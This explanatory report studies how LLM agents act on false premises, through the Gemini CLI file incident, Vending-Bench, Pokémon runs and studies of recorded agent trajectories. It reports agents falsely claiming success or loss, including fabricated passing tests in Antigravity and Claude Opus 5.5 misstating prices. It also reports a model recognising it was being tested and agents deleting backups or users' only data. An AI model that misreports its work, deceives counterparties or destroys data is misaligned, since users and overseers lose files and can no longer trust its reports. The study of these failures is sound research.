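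The BlackSwan method has the model predict what a write will achieve, then list specific ways the prediction could be wrong. The model looks for evidence only after the list is final, using the run so far and read-only commands. If the evidence confirms any suspicion, the agent has to propose a different action. The agent can still go ahead with the write if some suspicions remain unsettled.

On the challenge set, Qwen3.5-27B solved 58.4 percent of tasks with ReAct, 63.5 percent with ACCORD and 84.7 percent with BlackSwan. Oh and colleagues wrote their own version of ACCORD because its code wasn't public, and their version scored below the 69.8 percent that Jiang and colleagues reported. With Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.3-Flash, it solved fewer tasks than ReAct.

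A further experiment tested the effect of the written list separately from the effect of looking for evidence for or against the action. With a list, the model solved 81.6 percent of the challenge tasks when it looked for evidence against the action and 76.0 percent when it looked for evidence in favor. Without a list, it solved 72.7 and 72.6 percent. A model can apparently catch more of its own mistakes if it has to write down what might be wrong before it looks.

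The difference was clearest when an agent was about to finish. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) found that agents based on older models had reported success in 75.8 percent of the 1,879 failed AppWorld runs in which they reported an outcome. In the tests by Oh and colleagues, ACCORD rejected the final action in 1.8 percent of failed tasks and 4.1 percent of successful ones, while BlackSwan rejected it in 20.7 percent of failed tasks and 2.9 percent of successful ones.

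BlackSwan therefore still let the agent finish in about four out of five failed tasks. The most common error was failing to make a required change, at 16.1 per 100 tasks with BlackSwan and 24.9 with ACCORD. Checks on individual writes are poorly suited to finding these omissions because the agent never proposes the missing write.

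## The Gemini CLI file loss of July 2025

In July 2025, Gemini CLI lost track of where it had put files on a Windows computer and told Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, that they were gone for good. Gupta reported that the agent had destroyed the files because it carried on as if it had created a folder when it hadn't. News sites and incident databases repeated this account, but Gupta later found the files in the top-level folder of the C: drive.

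### The request and the commands

Gemini CLI is an open-source agent from Google that edits files and runs commands from a computer's terminal. The AI Agent Index's *Gemini CLI* gives its release date as 25 June 2025, and the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the incident to 21 July. Gupta worked at the cybersecurity firm Cyware and was not a developer, according to a Mashable report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*.

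Gupta had started the agent in a folder of coding experiments and asked it to rename that folder and move its contents to one called "anuraag_xyz project". Gupta published the log, and readers on the forum Hacker News went through it in a thread that the site frontpage reproduces. By their account, the run went roughly like this:

1. The agent wrote that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in.
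2. It ran `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"` to create the new folder. The two dots stand for the parent folder, which in this case was the desktop.
3. It ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, where the asterisk stands for every file in the current folder.
4. It looked at the current folder, found only subfolders left, and moved those separately.
5. Gupta couldn't find the new folder on the desktop. The agent searched for it without success and declared the data lost.

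For step 3 to work as Gupta intended, the new folder had to exist on the desktop, and the path in the command had to lead to it.

### Could the files have overwritten one another?

In a post titled "I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files", Gupta argued that step 2 had almost certainly failed and that the agent had treated it as a success. With no folder at the destination, Windows would have renamed each file "anuraag_xyz project". Each file would then have overwritten the one before, leaving only the last. Gupta admitted knowing almost nothing about how these Windows commands work and using AI to help write the analysis.

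The Windows `move` command renames a file when the target is not an existing folder, according to the community reference tldr's *move*. But according to Microsoft's documentation, the command prompts for confirmation before overwriting a file, unless it runs from a batch script (a file of stored commands) or the user has turned off the prompt.

The asterisk also affects the result because it can match several files. A commenter called layer8 pointed out that `move` refuses to move several files to a folder that doesn't exist, and stops with the error "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". In PowerShell, another Windows command line, `move` is short for a different command, Move-Item. According to Microsoft's documentation, Move-Item instead gives the first file the missing folder's name and then reports an error.

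| How the command runs | What happens if the folder is missing |
|---|---|
| Command Prompt, all files in one command | An error appears and no file moves |
| PowerShell, all files in one command | The first file takes the folder's name, an error appears, and the other files stay |
| Command Prompt, one command per file | The first file takes the folder's name, and Windows asks before overwriting it |
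| Batch script, one command per file | Each file overwrites the one before |

Only the last case matches Gupta's reconstruction. The log shows a single command with an asterisk, so for the reconstruction to be correct, Gemini CLI would have had to split that command into separate ones and run them without the usual confirmation prompt.

Another commenter, clippyplz, noticed that the command output in the log showed no file on the desktop named after the folder. One such file should have remained there if the files had overwritten one another.

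### Where the files went

Gupta later found the files in the root of the C: drive after a deeper search. In a comment on the GitHub bug report, quoted by a commenter on frontpage, Gupta reported the discovery, apologized for the alarm, and still considered the bug valid but "not nearly as severe".

Files can end up together in a folder only if that folder exists, so the commands must have led to a real folder other than the one on the desktop. It is less clear how that happened. The commenter Ukv suggested that `mkdir` had worked, but that Gemini CLI ran its commands from a different starting folder than the one it appeared to use. The two dots (`..`) would then have pointed somewhere other than the desktop. Another commenter, daxfohl, reasoned that the files still had to be somewhere and might be in the root folder.

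A 2026 report about Cursor, another coding agent, points to a third explanation. In *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, a reply to the user explains that certain quotation marks can reduce a path to the root of the drive when a command passes between PowerShell and Command Prompt. Gupta's folder name contained a space, so it needed quotation marks, and the files ended up in the root. These similarities suggest the same cause, but confirming it would require rerunning the same commands in the July 2025 version of Gemini CLI.

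### What the agent had observed

Whether this was precondition hallucination depends on what the agent had seen by each step.

| After this step | What the agent could observe | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Creating the folder | No error | Whether the folder was on the desktop |
| Moving the files | Only subfolders left in the old folder | Where the files had gone |
| Moving the subfolders | An empty old folder | Where everything had gone |
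| Searching for the new folder | No such folder on the desktop | Whether the files were elsewhere on the computer |

When the agent moved the files, nothing it had observed contradicted its claim that the folder was on the desktop. The lack of an error message even gave the claim some support, since `mkdir` normally prints nothing when it succeeds. The agent's mistake was an unverified assumption, not precondition hallucination in the strict sense. The same holds under Gupta's original account, in which `mkdir` failed silently. In ALFWorld, by contrast, the reply "Nothing happens" at least indicates that the agent's command had no effect.

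The check after step 3 covered the old folder instead of the destination. The old folder would be empty whether the files had been moved correctly, moved to the wrong place or deleted.

The agent could first have checked for the new folder right after `mkdir`, before moving any files. Listing the desktop would have shown that the folder wasn't there. Gemini CLI's documentation describes a tool for listing directories, but that tool searches the project's own folders. In the log, the agent repeatedly wrote that it could see only files inside the project directory, but its shell commands evidently reached further, so it could change a place that its normal tools couldn't inspect. It should have listed the desktop with a shell command, or told Gupta that it couldn't confirm the destination.

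### The apology as evidence

The agent began its closing message with "I have failed you completely and catastrophically" and blamed its own "gross incompetence". It wrote that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently" and that the loss was irreversible. Many reports quoted the message as a confession, and Gupta's reconstruction follows the same explanation.

The model generated the message from the record of the run, which was its only access to what had happened on the disk. It correctly reported that the project folder was empty, but its claim that `mkdir` had failed was a guess, and it had too little evidence to call the loss permanent. It said it couldn't search outside the project directory, so the files could have been elsewhere on the drive, as in fact they were.

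Commenters on frontpage disagreed about whether it is worthwhile to ask an agent to explain its mistakes. One argued that a model has no insight into its earlier behavior and only writes what a person might say. Another replied that it can still read a long log faster than the user and may spot a failed command. Both points apply here, so the agent's explanation needed the same checking as a stranger's theory about the log, starting with a search of the whole drive. A third commenter suggested inventing a record of actions the model never took and asking why it took them, since any reasons it gave could not come from memory.

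The false diagnosis did more harm than the misplaced move. Gupta wrote that the agent's responses, and later analyses by Gemini and Claude, had led to "a bad rabbit hole".

### The public record and Google's response

Published accounts also repeated the false diagnosis. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) reported that the agent had misinterpreted a single failed command and permanently deleted Gupta's work. The AI Incident Database's entry, which draws on that article, also describes the files as permanently deleted. Anyone who counts incidents from such entries would record a destructive failure, when the agent had moved the files to the wrong place and falsely reported them lost.

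Google had not responded to Mashable's request for comment when the article appeared. The OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025) states that Google issued urgent patches, but this AI-generated summary combines the reported file loss with a security flaw that allowed data theft, so the patches may have concerned only the flaw. Google has since announced that it is replacing Gemini CLI with a tool in its Antigravity line, according to *Post Google I/O I installed AGY, Then I Opened the Repo*.

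### A clearer contradiction in 2026

A test run in *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of failed command-line agents, fits the strict definition better. An agent using a Gemini model had to set up a shared directory, `/srv/shared`, with suitable permissions. It first tried to create the directory with `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights, but the system returned an error that `sudo` was not found.

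The agent then ran `mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research`. The shell runs the command after `&&` only if the one before it succeeds. The only error came from `sudo`, so the directory probably existed by then, but the user group `research` did not. The agent twice tried a longer command, which used a directory under `/tmp` and would also have added the users alice and bob, and got the same error both times. It then reported that it had set up the directory "with permissions and ACLs" (access control lists, which specify what each user or group may do with a file).

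The agent couldn't give the group access before the group existed, and every attempt to create it had visibly failed. Its report therefore contradicted what it had observed. Unlike Gupta's agent, it didn't need to look anywhere else, because the errors were already in its context.

This run destroyed nothing, but someone who trusted the report might have put files in the directory and expected the permissions to protect them.

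### When a false premise does lasting damage

A move is usually easy to reverse if the agent knows where the files went and hasn't overwritten anything. Gupta's agent couldn't reverse its move because it was looking for the files in the wrong place. Deleting or overwriting a file is harder to undo, and recovery depends on a copy that the agent hasn't touched.

The user kingarrrt describes such a case with Gemini CLI in *agent deletes user's .git*. The agent was repairing a project that used Git, a system that stores earlier versions of files in a folder called `.git`. It renamed this folder `.git.bak` as a backup, set up the repository again, and then deleted the backup while cleaning up. The local history survived only because the user's file system had kept its own snapshots.

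The deletion command required only an existing folder, but deleting the folder was harmless only if the old history also existed somewhere else. The agent could have checked this by looking for the earlier commits (saved versions) in the new repository. Treating the deletion as safe was precondition hallucination if the agent had already seen that those commits were missing, and an unsupported assumption otherwise.

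*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents damage users' files, lists further reports about Gemini CLI. In one, the tool read only part of a large file, then overwrote the whole file with that fragment. Its attempt to recover with Git made the loss worse. An agent that totals half the rows of a table also treats partial data as complete, but its wrong total leaves the original data intact.

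A commenter on frontpage described a similar failure with GitHub Copilot. After damaging a file, the agent wrote that it would delete the file and recreate it from memory, but its context no longer held enough of the original. The plan's precondition was a complete copy of the file, and the agent could have checked whether it had one by writing the new version under another name before deleting anything.

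Another suggested remedy was to confine the agent to a sandbox, an environment that limits which files it can change. Daxfohl objected that a sandbox wouldn't have helped Gupta because the deletion happened inside the project folder. The files have since been found outside that folder, so the objection is no longer persuasive. A strict sandbox would have blocked the move, but it would also have blocked the task, since Gupta had asked for a folder outside the project. A sandbox also wouldn't stop an agent from deleting the backup inside the permitted folder.

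### Reading the state back

Checking the result of each command before relying on it would have caught Gupta's problem early. For a move like this one, the agent could proceed as follows:

1. Create the folder, giving its full path from the drive letter onward.
2. List the parent folder by its full path and confirm that the new folder is there.
3. Move one file and confirm that it has arrived.
4. Move the rest, then compare the files at the destination with a list made beforehand.

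The full path is important. If the two dots led to the wrong place, a listing of `"..\anuraag_xyz project"` could have led there too and appeared to confirm the agent's assumption.

Ending the destination with a backslash also helps. Without it, Windows may treat the last part of the path as a new file name. A commenter showed that `move 1 ..\1\` fails with a message that the system can't find the path and that no files moved. The backslash guards against a missing folder, but not an existing folder in the wrong location.

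These checks take little time compared with the work that could be lost. Suppose that one move in 200 has a wrong destination, and that each such error destroys eight hours of work. The expected loss is 480/200 minutes, or 2.4 minutes per move, while a directory listing takes a second or two. Checking matters less when the user can easily reverse the move.

The confirmation has to come from the disk, because an agent can also falsely report that a check succeeded. In *Antigravity bug*, a user describes a session in which Google's Antigravity reported file changes and displayed a list of passing tests. The user inspected the project six times and found none of the changes. Two of the test files did not exist on the file system.

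## Vending-Bench and Pokémon: false beliefs in very long runs

Gemini CLI misplaced Gupta's files within a few commands, but in a run of thousands of steps, a false belief can do harm for much longer. In Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, agents tried to stock goods that were still in transit, and some never sold anything. In a livestreamed game of Pokémon, false statements entered an agent's goals and summaries and led it to pursue impossible goals.

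### From order to sale

Vending-Bench comes from Andon Labs, a company that also runs real vending machines with AI. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). A run lasts up to 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Each decision is simple, but a run uses about 25 million tokens.

Every sale depends on a chain of steps:

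| Step | What must hold first | How the agent can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The agent has emailed a real supplier the products, quantities, address and account number | The supplier's reply |
| Delivery | The supplier has shipped the goods, which takes a few days | An email saying that they have arrived |
| Stocking | The goods are in storage | A tool that lists the storage inventory |
| Sale | The goods are in the machine at a price customers will pay | A sales report each morning |

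The main agent handles email, research and money. A sub-agent does the physical work, such as moving goods from storage to the machine, and reports back. Each action advances the clock by five minutes to five hours, and the agent can skip to the next morning.

### Goods that had not arrived yet

After placing an order, the agent received an email with an expected arrival date. On the morning of that date, it assumed the goods had arrived and told the sub-agent to stock them. But deliveries could come later in the day, and when the items weren't in storage yet, the sub-agent reported an error. According to Backlund and Petersson, runs usually went wrong this way.

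At first, the agent only assumed that the goods had arrived. The email made it likely that they would arrive that day, but nothing showed that they already had. Once the sub-agent reported that they weren't in storage, any further claim that they had arrived contradicted the observed state and was precondition hallucination in the strict sense. The agent could have waited for the arrival email or checked storage again the next day.

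Claude 3.5 Sonnet did neither in its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days. It wrote to a nonexistent executive team about a "critical system failure", which suggests that it still thought the goods had arrived and the system was at fault. It also mistakenly thought the business would fail after ten days without sales, when the actual rule was ten days of unpaid fees.

Sonnet then declared the business closed, although it had no means of closing it. When the $2 daily fee continued, it treated the charge as evidence of theft and tried to report a cybercrime to the FBI. By its own count, it had lost $24 and still had $476.

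Other models reacted differently to the same mistake:

- In its worst run, o3-mini tried to find someone who could resolve the problem. Later it began writing out its tool calls as ordinary text, so they had no effect, and it continued this way for about 1,300 messages until the run ended.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro gave up and wrote that it was down to its last few dollars, although it had about half its starting money left. It had a tool for checking the balance.

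Claude 3.5 Haiku made the reverse error, a false negative. It checked storage once, before its goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It emailed the supplier every day with shorter and shorter deadlines, ending with one second, and demanded $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50. By then the goods were in storage, and Haiku was relying on an observation that had been correct but was out of date.

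One agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, recovered after declaring its business a failure at message 245 and spending hundreds of messages on complaints and stories about itself. At message 1,081 it noticed that an email about its goods was dated after its attempt to stock them. It realized that the goods had arrived after that attempt, so it had the sub-agent stock the machine and made some sales.

### The spread between runs

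Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and measured its final net worth, which includes cash and unsold goods. They compared the models with one person who played for five hours.

| Player | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Average units sold | Fewest units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 344 |
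| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 108 |

Sonnet, the best model on average, still had a run in which it sold nothing. It increased its net worth in three of its five runs, and o3-mini did so in four. In its best run, Sonnet tracked each product's remaining stock and average daily sales and noticed that sales rose at weekends. Sonnet also often asked the sub-agent what it had done, while other models generally gave instructions without following up.

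### Was full memory to blame?

The agents could see only the last 30,000 tokens of their history, though they could also store notes. To test whether full memory caused the failures, Backlund and Petersson compared the day this window filled with the day sales stopped. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window filled, while Haiku stopped 24 days before its window filled. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167.

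That correlation depends heavily on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which took 111 days to fill its window but stopped selling after 25. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81. Even this higher figure wouldn't show that full memory causes failure, because an agent that uses few messages a day will both fill its window and stop selling later.

Backlund and Petersson tested the effect of window size directly by giving GPT-4o mini context windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. The agents with larger windows did worse. The delivery error doesn't require forgetting, because the agents correctly remembered the arrival date they acted on.

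### The 2026 models

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the run to a year and scores only the final bank balance. Suppliers can now overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. The agents have better tools for notes and reminders. Their instructions also state that orders "will be automatically registered in your storage inventory when they arrive", so an agent can confirm a delivery by checking storage.

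The table gives average balances reported in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a post from September.

| Model | Average final balance, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, so agents still have room to improve.

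Early collapses seem to have disappeared among the best models. Andon Labs reports that these models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year. The spread of the scores supports this. GPT-6 Astra's average has a margin of $1,074, and a single run stuck at the starting $500 would have raised it to about $3,000 or more.

The scores can't show whether these models still sometimes try to stock goods too early, because an agent that makes this mistake and checks again the next day loses almost nothing. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, notes that final results alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. Part of the improvement could come from the clearer instructions and better tools, which Andon Labs changed along with the models.

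Other false claims are still common. Andon Labs writes that models "misremember prices all the time". It therefore counts a false price as a lie only if the correct price was in the model's context, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made up the figure on purpose. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 asked its supplier for a discount to $1.00 per soda. The supplier refused, and the model paid $1.35. Thirteen steps later, it told another supplier that it was paying $1.00.

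The first criterion doesn't reliably separate lying from hallucination. SPRING also described a failed attempt as a success while the correct inventory was in its prompt. Opus 5.5 had a motive to quote a lower price, which makes a lie more plausible, but a correct price in the context doesn't prove that the model used it. The second criterion is stronger. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous supplier's prices.

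Claude Fable 5.2 ranked 12th, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model recognized the test and recalled details from the Vending-Bench paper. It suspected that supplier closures were traps and complaints were test questions, and it placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Its suspicions were partly correct, since the benchmark does include dishonest suppliers and sudden closures. But a supplier that has closed in the simulation can't deliver anything, even if the closure is part of a test.

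### Pokémon: a required item that doesn't exist

In March 2025, the independent developer Joel Zhang began livestreaming Gemini 2.5 Pro as it played Pokémon Blue. Google describes the project in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its report on the model. During the first run, which took 813 hours, Zhang modified the software around the model as problems arose. The second run used the same version of the software throughout and took 406.5 hours.

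In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard instead wants an item called TEA, which doesn't exist in Blue. Gemini concluded several times that it needed TEA and, according to the report, spent "many, many hours" looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

Gemini searched for the item because of a rule error: it was wrong about what it needed to pass the guard. Its attempt to hand over the TEA is closer to precondition hallucination, because it could not have had any. Searching for a nonexistent item also gives a player little corrective feedback, since each empty room rules out only that room and there is always another to try.

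For the second run, Zhang told the model to play as if it were completely new to the game and to ignore what it knew about events and item locations. Google reports that the instruction seems to have prevented several hallucinations drawn from other Pokémon games. It may also have hurt the model's play at a few points where knowledge of the game would have helped.

### How a summary outlasts the evidence

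Other false beliefs lasted because of how the software managed the agent's memory. The game was far too long for the whole history to fit in the context, so the software shortened it:

1. Every 100 turns, it replaced the recent history with a summary.
2. Every 1,000 turns, it compressed the existing summaries again.
3. Throughout the game, the model also maintained a list of goals, including a primary, a secondary and a tertiary one.

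At any turn, the model therefore worked from roughly this context:

```
context = instructions + current game information + goals
          + earlier summaries + turns since the last summary
```

At turn 950, for example, it would have nine summaries and the last 50 turns.

Suppose the agent writes at turn 40 that it has given the guard a drink, although the guard refused to let it pass. Until turn 100, the guard's reply is still in the context and contradicts the claim. If the summary written then records that the guard has had a drink, the claim stays in the context without the reply that contradicts it. The compression at turn 1,000 works from the summaries, so it can't restore the reply.

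Google calls the worst form of this "context poisoning", in which false information about the game enters several parts of the context, such as the goals and the summary. This information could take a very long time to undo, though the report gives no exact durations. The model kept pursuing impossible goals and repeating the same false statements. In one example, it planned to enter and leave a house to see whether a guard would move out of the way.

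Some false entries are easier to correct than others. The software also gave the model current information from the game's memory and a map of the tiles it had explored, so a false claim about where the character was standing would conflict with this information at the next turn. To discover a false claim about an earlier conversation or a distant building, the agent would have to go back and check.

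Gemini could repeat a mistake by copying it from one summary to the next, whereas SPRING kept no written answers between steps, so it had to make the same mistake again each time.

### A critic that reads the same context

As a safeguard, Zhang's software ran another instance of Gemini, called Guidance Gemini, every 25 turns to read the same context, criticize the play and point out hallucinations. According to Google, Guidance Gemini sometimes caused the fixations itself. A critic that reads a summary that contains false claims has no better evidence than the player, much like the readiness check in the Verify-Backtrack Loop.

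Another developer had the same experience with Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 playing Pokémon Red. *Research Notes* describes adding a second model call that gave hints whenever the software summarized the context. The hints sometimes got the player out of a loop, but occasionally the second model treated a hallucination from the main conversation as true.

The same developer complained that a model could search for a door for a long time, then write that it could see the door after looking carefully, and walk straight in. In those cases, the evidence had been available throughout, so a fresh look at the screen would have helped more than advice based on the conversation.

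### Later Pokémon runs

Newer models get much further. *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal* describes a later race Zhang ran between the two models. Gemini 3 Pro earned all 16 badges and beat the game's hidden final opponent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had only four badges, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*. However, badges don't measure how many false entries Gemini 3 Pro wrote or how quickly it corrected them.

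The essay *on getting unstuck* suggests that such entries remained a problem for Claude models in Pokémon Red. When asked about the times Claude had got stuck, Claude Opus 4.7 said a common theme was that it had written down a false belief and then acted on it. This matches Google's account of Gemini, but like Gemini CLI's apology, it is a model's explanation after the fact and needs checking against the recorded runs.

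### A wrong date and a wrong record

If an agent wrongly assumes in the morning that its goods have arrived and they come that afternoon, the belief is true by evening. The vending agents failed because they reacted to the error message before the goods had time to arrive. A false record of a past event won't become true later, so someone has to find the entry and remove it.

The vending runs probably came to resemble the Pokémon runs once the agents had written down explanations for their failures. After Sonnet declared its business dead, it repeated the claim in its context each time it refused to continue. The same may apply to o3-mini, whose recent history filled with tool calls in the wrong format. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites Vending-Bench's misread delivery schedules as an example of how errors develop over long runs.

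A false note is dangerous mainly if the agent reads it again. In its better runs, Sonnet wrote long daily summaries to its scratchpad but never retrieved them, so an error in them would have affected it only while the original message was still in its context. Zhang's software showed Gemini its own summaries again at every turn.

Each problem therefore needs a different precaution. A vending agent should check storage on the expected arrival date and record when it checked. If storage is empty on Monday morning, the agent should record that rather than conclude that the supplier never sent the goods, because they could still arrive that afternoon. For an agent that relies on summaries, the software could save the observation behind each important claim, such as the guard's exact reply, so that the claim can be checked against it later.

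## Recorded agent runs: how early errors spread

The false beliefs in the Vending-Bench and Pokémon runs lasted for hundreds of steps, but a few memorable runs can't show how often an early error spreads. Four studies from 2026 looked for patterns in larger collections of recorded runs. Besides precondition hallucination, they counted errors such as bad plans, malformed commands and misread instructions, so their figures describe how errors in general spread and give only a rough idea of how many involve a precondition.

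### If every step failed independently

The simplest model gives the agent the same chance p of making an error at every step, whatever happened before. The chance that a run of n steps contains no error is then

(1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.03 and n = 28, the chance of an error-free run is about 43 percent. Over 100 steps, it falls to about 5 percent. These figures are not success rates, because an agent can make an error and still complete its task.

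One way to test the model is to make tasks longer and see how success changes, as Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) did in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*. In one environment, GPT-5-mini wrote plans for two simulated robot arms that had to move colored cubes. It solved 93 percent of the shortest tasks, then 41, 26 and 7 percent as the tasks grew longer. If each increase had added one subtask as easy as the first and independent of it, the last three figures would have been about 86, 79 and 74 percent.

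The added subtasks may have been harder, or early mistakes may have caused later steps to fail. One failed plan illustrates the second possibility. An arm grasped a cube, then moved to another and tried to grasp it without releasing the first. The gripper stayed full, so every later grasp in the plan was bound to fail. Success rates alone can't show how often this happens, because they don't record which step went wrong.

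### Labelling the first mistake

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined individual steps in 2,518 agent runs. Agents repaired software in 565 runs, carried out tasks in a Linux terminal (which the researchers call computer use) in 1,851, and analyzed biological data in 102. A selection of 1,423 runs forms the TRAVERSE benchmark, released in September 2026.

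A step counts as an error if it meets three conditions:

- The agent commits to a thought or action that affects the task, and isn't merely reading something.
- The thought or action is wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point.
- It leads the task away from a solution.

The first mistake is the earliest such step. The second condition rules out errors caused by a faulty display, as the strict definition of precondition hallucination does.

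Two annotators looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step contained the first one (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). For the software and computer-use runs, the researchers took labels for every step from existing datasets and verified them.

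Gemini 3.1 Pro then sorted 6,967 mistakes from these runs into 78 types within ten families. A second model agreed reasonably well on the family (kappa 0.66) but often chose a different type (kappa 0.30). The family totals are therefore much more reliable than the counts for individual types.

### Errors come in series

In the software runs, a step was wrong 3.0 percent of the time after a correct step and 40.4 percent after a wrong one. In the computer-use runs, the figures were 5.3 and 58.1 percent, so errors did not occur independently in either set.

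Rahman and colleagues stop at these rates, but they are enough to build a two-state chain, a model in which the chance of an error depends only on whether the previous step was wrong. Let a be the error rate after a correct step and b the rate after a wrong one. Then

```
average length of a series of errors = 1 / (1 − b)
long-run share of wrong steps        = a / (a + 1 − b)
```

For software, the first formula gives 1/0.596, or about 1.7 steps, and the second gives 0.03/0.626, or about 5 percent. The table compares the chain with the recorded runs.

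| | Software | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Average series of errors, from the chain | 1.7 steps | 2.4 steps |
| Share of wrong steps, from the chain | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Share of wrong steps, recorded | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Runs without an error, from the chain | 40% | 18% |
| Runs without an error, recorded | 54% | 55% |

The fourth row assumes that every run has the average length, about 30 steps for software and 31 for computer use. The chain predicts the share of wrong steps well but not the share of error-free runs. Errors were concentrated in fewer runs than the chain predicts, especially in computer use. Variation in run length probably explains some of the gap, but some runs also seem to have been more prone to error from the start.

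Differences in task difficulty alone could produce a jump like the one from 3.0 to 40.4 percent. Suppose that 90 percent of tasks are easy, with a 1 percent chance of an error at each step, that 10 percent are hard, with a 50 percent chance, and that no error affects another. A step would still be wrong about 43 percent of the time after a wrong step and 3.6 percent of the time after a correct one, because most wrong steps come from hard tasks.

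Rahman and colleagues found some evidence that errors cause further errors. Gemini labelled each mistake as either new or a consequence of an earlier one, and the share labelled new fell from 58 percent in the first third of a run to 39 percent in the last. Invalid commands and other faulty actions made up 45 percent of all mistakes but 24 percent of first mistakes, while reasoning and planning errors made up 35 percent of all mistakes and 46 percent of first ones. These figures fit a pattern in which an agent first adopts a false premise or a bad plan, then issues commands that can't work.

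Those labels are a model's judgments about cause, made after it read the whole run. None of the four studies ran the stronger test of correcting the first mistake, letting the agent continue, and comparing the result with continuations from the uncorrected step.

### Noticing a mistake and recovering from it

Rahman and colleagues count a run as recovered if the agent solves the task despite a first mistake. Agents recovered in 30.5 percent of the runs that contained a mistake. In 38.5 percent of those runs, a judge model found that the agent never acknowledged the mistake in its later reasoning. When agents did acknowledge a mistake, they were usually reacting to an error message. They caught it without an error message in only about one run in seven.

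Results differed between the two main kinds of task. Software agents overlooked the mistake in 76 percent of runs but still solved the task in 72 percent. Computer-use agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19 percent of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since software tests expose bugs and confirm repairs. This explanation is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

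Within each kind of task, agents that noticed their mistake recovered about as often as those that didn't, with rates differing by at most two percentage points. An agent may notice that something went wrong but misidentify the cause, as when DeepSeek-V3 failed to clean a towel in ALFWorld and blamed the sink. Agents may also notice mainly serious mistakes, which are harder to recover from, and this would hide any benefit of noticing.

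A correct last step is weak evidence that a run succeeded. About 84 percent of the failed software and computer-use runs ended on a step labelled correct. The first-mistake figures leave out the roughly 43 percent of all failed runs in which annotators found no single decisive mistake.

An agent can solve a task while acting on a harmful false premise. In one run, an agent got the message "No space left on device" and cleared the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the run still counted as solved. Clearing it was harmless only if nobody needed the contents, which was at best an unsupported assumption. Across all the runs, a model that looked for unsafe actions flagged 65, and 54 percent of them were in steps labelled correct.

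### Models that look for the first mistake

If a model could reliably find the first mistake, a developer could use it to stop or correct a run early. Rahman and colleagues tested six models on the runs in TRAVERSE that contained a mistake. The table gives the results for four of them.

| Model | Software, exact step (%) | Software, within three steps (%) | Computer use, exact step (%) | Computer use, within three steps (%) |
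|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8 | 45.8 | 29.9 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9 | 48.7 | 32.3 | 53.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2 | 17.3 | 24.6 | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9 | 31.5 | 27.7 | 46.8 |

No model found the exact step in more than a third of these runs. The models did better on the much shorter biology runs, where GPT-5.5 reached 63 percent. Newer versions of several of these models now exist.

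Deciding whether a run contained any mistake looks easier, but the best scores were only slightly better than those from flagging every run. The study reports F1, which combines the share of flawed runs that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. The best F1 was 69.9 percent on software and 88.2 percent on computer use. Flagging every run would score 67.5 and 85.7 percent, because 306 of the 600 software runs and 541 of the 721 computer-use runs were flawed.

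The models also made different kinds of errors. GPT-5.5 caught 82 percent of the flawed software runs, but 39 percent of the runs it flagged had no mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32 percent of the flawed runs.

The researchers then trained a much smaller model, called Scout, to label each step. It has 4 billion parameters and learned from 1,904 labelled software and computer-use runs. It first imitated written explanations of the labels, then practiced with a reward. For a run containing a mistake, the reward was

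reward = 0.7 × (share of correct steps recognized × share of wrong steps recognized) + 0.3 × v,

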